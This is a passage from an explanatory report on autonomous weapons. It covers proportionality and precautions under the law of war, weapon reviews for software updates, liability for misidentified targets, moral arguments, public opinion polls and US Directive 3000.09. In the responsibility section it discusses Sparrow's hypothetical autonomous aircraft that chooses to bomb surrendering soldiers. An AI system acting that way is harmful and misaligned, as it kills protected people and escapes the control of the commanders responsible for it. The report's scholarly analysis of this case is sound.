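The proportionality rule (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) compares the civilian harm and military advantage that an attacker could reasonably expect before the attack. In one of Schmitt's examples, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

Software can already help estimate civilian harm, which is one half of this comparison. US planners use a procedure that estimates civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. The estimate determines how senior the officer who approves the attack must be, and that officer weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, because it depends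 so much on context. For example, destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

Schmitt suggests that people could weigh military gain against civilian deaths in advance. A commander might decide that destroying a tank justified at most two expected civilian deaths, and program that limit into the weapon. The limit would have to be very conservative. Software could raise it for a tank that was part of a large concentration, or lower it for one driving away from the front.

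However, a preset limit that was reasonable in the morning may be too high by evening if the enemy has begun to collapse. The ICRC adds that a commander who does not know which tank the weapon will find, or where, cannot estimate the harm in specific terms and must therefore ensure that every possible strike would be proportionate.

It is also unclear whether to assess strikes separately or together when one launch leads to several. Ten strikes that each stay within a limit of two civilian deaths could kill twenty civilians in total. The ICRC would let a commander consider the overall advantage if the strikes belonged to a single, finite attack, such as one on the radars of an air-defence system. Otherwise the commander would have to justify each strike separately.

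### Precautions

Article 57 imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible given both military and humanitarian considerations.

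The ICRC and Schmitt largely agree about what this means for the choice of weapon. Schmitt argues that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm, as long as the alternative would be about as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. If a surveillance drone could help identify the target and the force could spare one, the attacker would have to use it. The ICRC says attackers cannot use their weapon's speed to excuse a failure to take precautions if they could have chosen a weapon that allowed a person to intervene. By the same logic, a commander with an autonomous weapon that would harm fewer civilians might be obliged to use it.

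### How long a judgement remains valid

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes it. Suppose a commander sees soldiers board the bus at 10:00 and launches a munition programmed to find it. The bus is a military objective while it carries them. The soldiers get off at 10:20, several families get on, and the munition hits the bus at 10:40. The classifier identified the bus correctly, so a more accurate one would not have prevented the strike.

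On one view, the commander's judgement before launch is enough if limits on area, duration and type of target leave little room for change. The United States (2020) told the GGE that one use of autonomous functions is to engage specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) treats the key issue as whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A commander who took this view could launch a munition at the bus if it would abort its attack after five minutes and the soldiers could not have got off by then. Supporters can point out that other weapons also leave a gap between decision and impact. Gunners cannot recall an ordinary artillery shell, and the law does not require them to check the target again while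 the shell is in the air.

The other view is that the assessment must stay current until impact. This view rests mainly on the duty to cancel an attack, which would achieve little if attackers could avoid it by not watching. The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. A supporter of the first view could answer that the duty applies only when a problem "becomes apparent", and that nothing can become apparent to a commander whose munition has no radio link. But the duty to take care in choosing weapons may have required the commander to choose a munition with a link.

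The ICRC's own position combines parts of both views. It holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a decision after that. It compares this with the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. At activation, the commander must be able to conclude that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout its area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander could not conclude this about the bus for 40 minutes, because passengers get on and off. It is easier to conclude about a tank, which will not turn into a civilian vehicle, although its crew might surrender or park next to a clinic. In practice, the two views therefore differ little when a weapon flies briefly towards a tank, but they differ a great deal when it searches for hours where civilians live.

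### The ICRC's proposed rules

Al-Monitor (August 2026) reported that the ICRC was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's two-tier approach would ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people.

The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain how it works and what it will do. Using one would amount to firing without knowing what it will hit. The ICRC says that weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, as are some swarms. This category is very broad, since most modern image recognition relies on machine learning, and engineers often cannot explain why a network gave a particular image a particular label. But if the network stays fixed after testing, they may still be able to predict how often it will fail in given conditions. The ICRC's argument is stronger for software that keeps learning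 after launch, because tests of the earlier version may no longer apply.

Schmitt's analysis suggests another objection, which is that existing law considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could use it discriminately in the circumstances it is meant for. An army could lawfully use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians against tanks in an empty desert, as long as the weapon could not leave the area. Schmitt compares this with Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles in 1991, which were lawful against troops in open desert but not when Iraq fired them at cities.

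Under the wording the ICRC proposed in August, the ban on anti-personnel systems would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording resembles that of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC argues that a person can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. A swarm that could not recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter (Article 40). The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

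Under Schmitt's reasoning, this ban would be either unnecessary or too strict. An anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is already illegal if it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and existing law would not forbid a future weapon that could do so reliably. None of the tests described earlier shows that software can do this. The ban would also let a weapon attack a troop carrier with ten soldiers inside but not a soldier walking beside it. The ICRC could reply that this difference is justified because software is much less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a troop carrier than a civilian for a soldier.

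Autonomous weapons not covered by either ban could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The GGE's drafts contained this limit in 2025, but the draft report of July 2026 omitted it, and the ICRC asked delegates to restore it. The limit would rule out an autonomous attack on the bus. It would also rule out autonomous attacks on ordinary lorries and vans while they are carrying troops, when they are lawful targets, and this might encourage armies to use more of them. The limit is also hard to apply to a hobby drone fitted with a grenade. If such a drone is military only because of its use, the limit would prohibit automatic defences against it.

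The ICRC would further limit how long and how widely a weapon may search and how many targets it may attack. It would allow the weapon's use only where no civilians are present, which would exclude almost every town. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would need a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

A more general objection is that states do not need new rules. A 2017 US paper on the Department of Defense's website calls the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. The ICRC agrees that carefully applying existing law should already produce many of the limits it proposes, but says states disagree about what the law requires and a treaty would settle the question. It also acknowledges that past treaties have banned weapons that armies could sometimes have used lawfully.

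### The argument that autonomy protects civilians

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm. Weapons could disable themselves when no longer needed. Software could alert commanders to civilians they had missed and estimate the effects of an attack more accurately. Weapons that find and follow their own targets could hit them more precisely, with smaller warheads. Machines could also reduce the need for soldiers to shoot back immediately in self-defence.

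Most of the paper's examples support precision or better information more than letting machines choose targets. For instance, American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it, but people had chosen the bridge as the target. A more relevant example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions, which use sensors to find tanks and other armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided over the area. It shows how autonomous selection can be better than a cruder weapon, but not that it is better than a guided weapon with a person choosing each target.

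The argument about self-defence is stronger. A soldier under fire may shoot at a doubtful target because hesitating could be fatal, whereas a commander who risks only a robot can wait. Failing to fire at a real threat then does less harm, so under the earlier firing rule the probability needed to justify firing is higher. This benefit depends on commanders programming the robot to wait.

Schmitt argues that critics also tend to hold machines to a higher standard than people. As examples of human error, he cites the Vincennes and the American pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994 after flying close enough to look at them. Compassion can restrain soldiers, but other emotions have contributed to massacres. The law requires attackers to act reasonably, not perfectly. However, Schmitt's article states that no fully autonomous weapons had "left the drawing board", when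 the Harpy had already been in service for about two decades.

The dispute has continued since. In *Beyond the Ban*, Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller compare how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers three critics of his earlier work and doubts that they will ever agree about the weapons' potential. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that governments focus on reducing mistaken attacks instead of on human control as a process. Comparing how often people and machines attack the wrong target in similar conditions would be a good way to settle the dispute, but armed forces do not publish those figures.

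### Reviewing weapons and software updates

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Schmitt notes that they generally do not assess proportionality or precautions, since these depend on the particular attack. A weapon that passes review can therefore still be illegal to use in some attacks.

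Software complicates legal review because a weapon may change after it has been reviewed. The ICRC says states must conduct a new review if a modification alters how the weapon works or what effects it has, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Schmitt also thinks any significant modification requires a new review. US Air Force policy already required reviews of planned modifications in 2011. US policy requires two legal reviews of a new autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding.

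A correction to a map display would probably not need a new review, but a retrained target classifier would. The retrained model might recognise a new enemy vehicle but begin to confuse ambulances with troop carriers, so reviewers could not rely on the old model's test results. An army that updated its drones weekly to keep up with enemy disguises would have to test and review them very quickly, or fly them with unreviewed software. Even weekly reviews would be too slow for a weapon that kept learning during an attack.

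States conduct these reviews themselves, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the results. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a state reviewed an update or what its lawyers concluded.

### Who is responsible for a misidentified ambulance

Suppose a commander orders an operator to launch a munition that will spend half an hour searching a road for enemy troop carriers. Its classifier mistakes a dust-covered ambulance for a troop carrier, and the munition kills the driver and a patient. The law gives ambulances special protection, so the attack would be a serious crime if it were deliberate.

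The operator is probably not a criminal. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that war crimes generally require intent or recklessness (knowingly accepting the risk of the result). An operator who knew that ambulances were using the road and that the classifier could not recognise them might be guilty, but one who had reliable reports that the road was clear and a weapon that had passed its tests would not be. Helping to cause the deaths is not enough, and *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) notes that the necessary mental state is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably.

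The same test applies to the commander's own order. Commanders can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but Crootof argues that this doctrine does not fit the case because the munition cannot form an intention and so cannot commit a crime. If the operator is innocent too, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. But a commander who learned of the error after the first ambulance and sent the same munition down the same road again would be knowingly taking a risk. Armed forces can also discipline people for carelessness that falls short of a crime.

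Developers could be guilty if they deliberately programmed the munition to attack ambulances. If they had merely trained it on too few pictures of dusty vehicles, the victims' families might sue the company for negligence. Rethinking SLIC considers such lawsuits promising because civil liability does not require the mental state that criminal law does. However, foreign victims may struggle to bring a case, and American courts often protect contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications.

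*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) argues that military AI creates difficulties for individual responsibility but no unique ones for state responsibility. The state chose to use the munition, and it owes reparation if the attack broke international law. But many lawyers hold that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has not broken the law. If that is right, and everyone in this case took reasonable care, neither a person nor the state is liable. The same gap exists when a human pilot makes a reasonable mistake, and *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) describes it as built into the law of armed conflict.

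Crootof's 2016 proposal would close the gap for autonomous weapons by making states strictly liable for serious violations, including this one. The families would have to show that the state's weapon hit the ambulance, but not that anyone was careless. The state would then pay compensation without anyone being convicted of a crime. Crootof argues that states can afford to pay and are best placed to make the weapons safer. Separating compensation from guilt might also make states more willing to accept responsibility. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting fault, and it has made smaller voluntary payments to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq.

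Under this proposal, a state would have to pay for a machine's reasonable mistakes but not for a pilot's, so it would have a financial reason to prefer the pilot even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Crootof's 2022 proposal avoids this problem by extending compensation to civilian harm in war more generally, whatever the weapon, but it would cost states much more, and they may be less likely to accept it. Either system would need a court or commission with power over the state that fired, and the United States contested the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the Iran Air case. The victims' families would also need evidence of whose munition it was, and an attack without a radio link may not leave any.

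## Moral arguments and what surveys say people accept

An autonomous weapon could be legal and still be wrong to use, or it could be the most humane option available, in which case refusing to use it would need a justification. Roboticists and philosophers have argued about these possibilities since the 2000s. Campaigners also cite opinion polls, partly because a clause in the law of war refers to the public conscience.

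### Machines without fear or anger

The best-known moral case for autonomous weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about the death of a friend. In a 2006 US Army survey that Arkin cites, about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to hitting civilians or damaging property needlessly. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can wait until it is surer of its target. If robots obeyed the law of war more reliably than soldiers, fewer civilians would die, and armies would have a strong moral reason to use them.

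In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin presents better-than-human performance as a hypothesis and a goal, and accepts that the robots would still make mistakes. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program between the targeting software and the weapon that would block an attack unless the mission required it and no rule prohibited it. But the governor relies on the classifier's labels. If the classifier labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the governor will approve the attack even if it applies every rule correctly. Arkin's technical report on the design, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, described its first steps as "very preliminary".

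*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, adds that fewer soldiers and drone pilots in an army that uses the machines would suffer psychological harm from killing, and fewer young people would carry the guilt of having killed wrongly.

Critics usually reply that Arkin's argument depends on a prediction about performance, and that no published test shows software can tell fighters from civilians. The prediction also has to specify where the weapon will operate. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that even a rifle's reliability depends on where it is used, since it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. A robot might outperform soldiers at attacking tanks in open country and do much worse in a town. None of this refutes Arkin's principle, and anyone who objects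 only to poor performance would have to drop that objection if the weapons did well in tests.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz dispute the principle itself. They argue that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and make killing more of an authorised routine. Emotions can also prevent atrocities, as when a soldier refuses to shoot villagers out of pity. Arkin could answer that the governor would also block the attack, because the order is illegal. But the government that gives the order may also control the governor's software, and rewriting a program is easier than persuading a thousand soldiers.

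### Who answers for a death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when the aircraft itself made the decision.

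Sparrow's argument starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers the designers, the commander and the machine itself. The designers built the machine to make choices they could not predict, and they may have warned the army about this. The commander launched it but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices follow from the commander's order. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Since it would be unfair to blame any of them, Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical.

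Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, share Sparrow's assumptions about just war but think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, rather than who is responsible. Engineers build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods, and if one of those floods destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. People accept this because the safety standard was reasonable and officials can be asked to defend it. In the same way, a government could set a limit on how often a weapon may kill the wrong person. If the weapon exceeded the limit, the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the operator or the officials who approved it, depending on what had gone wrong.

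A weakness of the comparison is that people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, whereas civilians in a war zone would bear the risk of a weapon that a foreign army chose, perhaps to protect its own soldiers. A fair standard would presumably require those civilians to be at least as safe as they would be with human soldiers.

Michael Robillard thinks Sparrow's problem rests on a confusion. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that it is incoherent to treat a machine as making real decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. Either the machine really decides and is responsible, or it is carrying out decisions that people made when they designed and deployed it, and they are responsible. He prefers the second view and compares the weapon to a human institution in physical form.

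Arkin draws a related distinction between two senses of autonomy. Philosophers associate the word with free will and moral agency, which no robot has, while roboticists mean only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed. The Harpy is autonomous in the roboticist's sense, so Sparrow's example of surrendering soldiers applies poorly to it. The people who load its library of radar signatures and set its search area can answer for those choices. Sparrow's worry applies more strongly to a classifier that hundreds of people trained on millions of images, because nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake.

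Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another solution: a sufficiently senior person could volunteer in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". This would give generals a reason to be careful about which machines they approved. It is less clear that it would be fair to punish a general for an error that no amount of care could have prevented, and Sparrow's premise required fairness.

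Ordinary people seem to see less of a responsibility gap than Sparrow does. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) told Americans about a strike that killed civilians, varying how autonomous the weapon was. Approval of the strike fell as autonomy rose, but participants blamed the commanders and operators about as much in every version. An experiment like this cannot determine whether that blame was fair.

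### Death by a process that cannot understand it

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, brought the dignity argument to governments in 2013. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* said that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. He told the UN Human Rights Council that taking any life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a similar argument from human rights in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), writing that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

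The argument's first premise is that killing a person can be right only if someone who understands the value of that life has considered whether to take it. Its second is that a machine does not understand that value. It follows that an autonomous weapon wrongs the people it kills even when they are lawful targets and the weapon makes no mistakes. Human Rights Watch bases the objection on the treatment of the target, whom it says the algorithm reduces to data points.

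Critics reply that other weapons can also kill without anyone weighing the victims' lives. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and an artillery crew may shell a map reference without learning who was there. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of ordinary warfare violates it.

Supporters can answer that someone considered the artillery attack, at least in outline, and had some idea of who was likely to be at that map reference. But the commander who launches a Harpy has also thought about what it will probably find. The difference is one of degree, and it grows with the time and area the weapon has to search. The comparison with mines could count against autonomous weapons, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the main reason for that ban was that mines go on killing civilians long after a war.

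Sparrow later offered a more modest version in *Robots and respect* (2016), based on the basic respect that even enemies in war owe each other. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still thinks it strong enough to justify a ban. Jenkins and Purves, in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), call the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They also suggest that using machines is compatible with respect if the machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Someone who lives next door to a target might well prefer a machine with a 1% chance of hitting the wrong house to a thoughtful pilot with a 2% chance.

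Opponents of these weapons disagree about how much to rely on the argument from dignity. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to put it first, because better software could one day keep machines from hitting the wrong people but could not resolve the objection about dignity. Sharkey (2018) prefers to combine several objections, because the concept of dignity is ambiguous and other weapons and technologies also compromise it.

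### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, find many of the philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons lacking in substance and offer two of their own. One is that moral judgement cannot be written down as a set of rules, so no program can replace it. But a machine that learns from examples does not need written rules and might still reach the right answers.

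Their second objection grants that it might. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and joins the army in a just war because it lets him kill its members legally. He attacks only lawful targets and never breaks a rule. Most people would still find something wrong with sending him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine doesn't hate anyone, but it cannot act for the right reasons either, since it has no reasons of its own.

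Robillard's reply applies here too. If the machine is carrying out human decisions, the relevant reasons are those of the people who designed and launched it, and these may be good. It is also doubtful that having no reasons is as bad as having hateful ones. The racist soldier is troubling partly because of what he might do when nobody is watching. Purves and colleagues present their objection as one consideration among others, so saving enough lives could outweigh it.

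### Missiles, advice and very accurate machines

The arguments differ in which systems they cover.

| Argument | Shooting down a missile | Decision support | A machine more accurate than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance (for) | Applies, and the record is good | Applies if people and software together make fewer mistakes | Applies fully |
| Responsibility (against) | Hardly applies, as a correct shot kills nobody | Applies if the person could not have caught the error | Still applies to the remaining errors |
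| Dignity (against) | Does not apply | Applies if approval is a formality | Still applies |
| Right reasons (against) | Does not apply | Applies if approval is a formality | Still applies, but lives saved may outweigh it |

The entries for missiles hold only if the target is a missile. If the crew of an automatic battery has reason to think airliners are nearby, all three objections apply again.

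The moral objections to autonomous weapons also apply to some decision-support systems, even though the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes them. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, knowing only that the target is male, has not deliberated about that person's life in any sense Heyns would recognise. The officer can be held responsible, but if they had no way to notice a mistake, blaming them is unfair for much the same reason that Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander.

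Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in an operation and machines would wrongly kill 5. People who reject the machines purely on grounds of dignity would have to accept 15 more wrongful deaths to avoid killing by machine. Some might, just as many people reject torture even when it would save lives. But if the figures were reversed, Arkin's principle would require armies to keep the machines out of that operation. The principle also doesn't support fielding them before finding out which figures are right.

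### What pollsters asked

The most widely cited polls are three that Ipsos conducted online for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. In the first, in January 2017, 56% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 24% did not. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that in late 2018, 61% of 18,795 adults in 26 countries were opposed and 22% were in favour. Support was highest in India (50%) and Israel (41%), and opposition was highest in Turkey (78%). *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports almost the same split in the third poll, with 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed and 21% in favour. The overall figures are averages across countries, and the list of countries changed between polls.

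The survey question began with a statement that the United Nations was "reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2021). This introduction described the weapons as able to select and attack targets "without human intervention" and contrasted them with existing drones. Respondents were then asked how they felt about the use of these weapons in war. The introduction did not specify whether the weapons would attack people or missiles, or whether they would make more mistakes than soldiers.

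In the 2018 poll, 66% of opponents said the weapons crossed a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill (Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*). In the 2017 poll, 29% of respondents under 35 supported using the weapons, compared with 18% of those aged 50 to 64 (Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*).

A different question can produce a larger majority. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that 74% of women and 71% of men in a European poll wanted their own country to work for a treaty banning the weapons. Some people who would not call themselves opponents of the weapons may still see no harm in a treaty.

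There is less evidence about soldiers. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that about 55% opposed autonomous weapons. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter writes that most of the military personnel in the survey were also opposed, but a survey of the general public includes few of them. The Israeli experiments described earlier had a much larger military sample, but they tested decision support, not autonomous weapons.

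Familiarity with AI does not seem to make Americans more comfortable with these weapons. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compared attitudes to autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons in national samples from 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons.

### What changes people's answers

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, doubted that the opposition in such polls was fixed. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question but gave some of them more context. Support rose when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and rose a good deal when the weapons would protect American troops. Carpenter criticised this way of measuring public conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge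 on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that Carpenter had shown widespread opposition, but that it weakens when the weapons seem more necessary.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the moral arguments more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion*. They gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-approved operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and asked them to choose between the two. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in whether the text made clear that military leaders would be responsible for civilian deaths.

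When the risk was equal, participants were substantially averse to the autonomous drone. When it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target, many more chose it. Naming a responsible officer made no detectable difference, and a follow-up survey found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. Americans therefore seem to be swayed more by Arkin's argument than by Sparrow's or Heyns's.

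This is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos poll, in which most opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. People may choose the moral reason from a list to express strong dislike, then abandon it when the alternative would kill more civilians. Another possible explanation is that the experiment made participants choose between two drones, so they could not answer that neither should attack. It also gave them the error rates as established facts, which no real commander or voter has.

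In *Mind over Metal* (2026), the same group, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, ran a similar survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons.

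### Opposed in principle, divided in practice

In the largest recent survey, the same people's answers depended heavily on the question. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos question 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with several statements, including one that ruled out letting machines decide who lives or dies unless a person is in control. They also rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate six military uses of AI were, including identifying possible targets for air strikes and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

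| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death (agreement) | AI identifies targets for air strikes (appropriateness) | Autonomous defence system (appropriateness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
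| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Yet people in every country agreed strongly with a principle that seems to rule it out.

People who hold both views are not necessarily contradicting themselves. They may have pictured the system shooting down drones, or thought that whoever switches it on keeps control of it. The wording also makes the system easier to accept, because it describes the system as defensive and its targets as the enemy. A question about a system that destroys whatever its software classifies as the enemy might have produced lower scores. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

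Principled opposition predicted lower ratings for the autonomous system, but people's general belief in the benefits of AI was about four times as strong a predictor. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses. They may fear that an enemy will get military AI first, but one survey cannot establish that. Many respondents also gave no opinion. In France, only 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous system, while 904 answered the question about the general principle. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose people have more experience of such weapons than most.

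### The public conscience in the law of war

Polls matter legally because of the Martens clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the modern version, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, that the public conscience rejects them, and that using them would therefore violate the clause.

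Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On a broad reading, the clause alone can make a weapon illegal. On a narrow one, it only confirms that customary law continues to apply where treaties don't cover an issue, and public revulsion has no legal effect until states turn it into a rule. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find that nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance. Even on the narrow reading, public conscience can matter politically, and it has helped start negotiations to ban other weapons.

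A poll also may not measure conscience, because the word implies a considered moral judgement and most respondents have probably thought about autonomous weapons for less than a minute. Majorities have approved of practices that later generations considered obviously wrong, so a 61% majority on either side would not settle whether Heyns or Arkin was right.

The changes in people's answers weaken both sides' use of the polls. A campaigner who cites the 61% relies on a question that left out how the weapons perform, and the experiments suggest many of those opponents would reconsider if they believed the weapons made fewer mistakes. Participants in the experiments accepted a hypothetical drone that was less likely to hit the wrong person, so a government cannot cite their answers to justify a drone that nobody has shown to meet that condition. The ranking in the nine-country survey is more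 reliable than any single percentage, since respondents in each country rated all six uses and gave the lowest rating to the one that kills without human intervention.

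## Limits set by governments and AI companies

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. Apart from the general law of war, the only limits are the rules governments set for their own forces and the terms AI companies write into their contracts. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, and its officials sometimes describe them as stricter than they are.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

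The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such requirement. A former official whose office rewrote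 the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought the rules banned them.

The directive also leaves "appropriate" undefined. Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 this was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the surroundings. A gun shooting at missiles far out at sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the wording doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

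The directive works mainly through its review procedure. Officials must first determine whether a system is a weapon, because the directive does not apply to software that only advises. They then ask whether an operator selects each target or "specific target group". A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous.

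An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, each time from three senior officials. Before formal development, they check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that the weapon will stop or consult an operator if it can't stay within those limits. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check for realistic test results, trained operators, a full legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, the approval process starts again.

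There are four exemptions from this senior review. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defence of crewed platforms and bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal force such as jamming against equipment. Applied to systems like those described earlier, the rules appear to work as follows:

| System | Category | Senior review |
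|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Supervised defence against missiles | Exempt |
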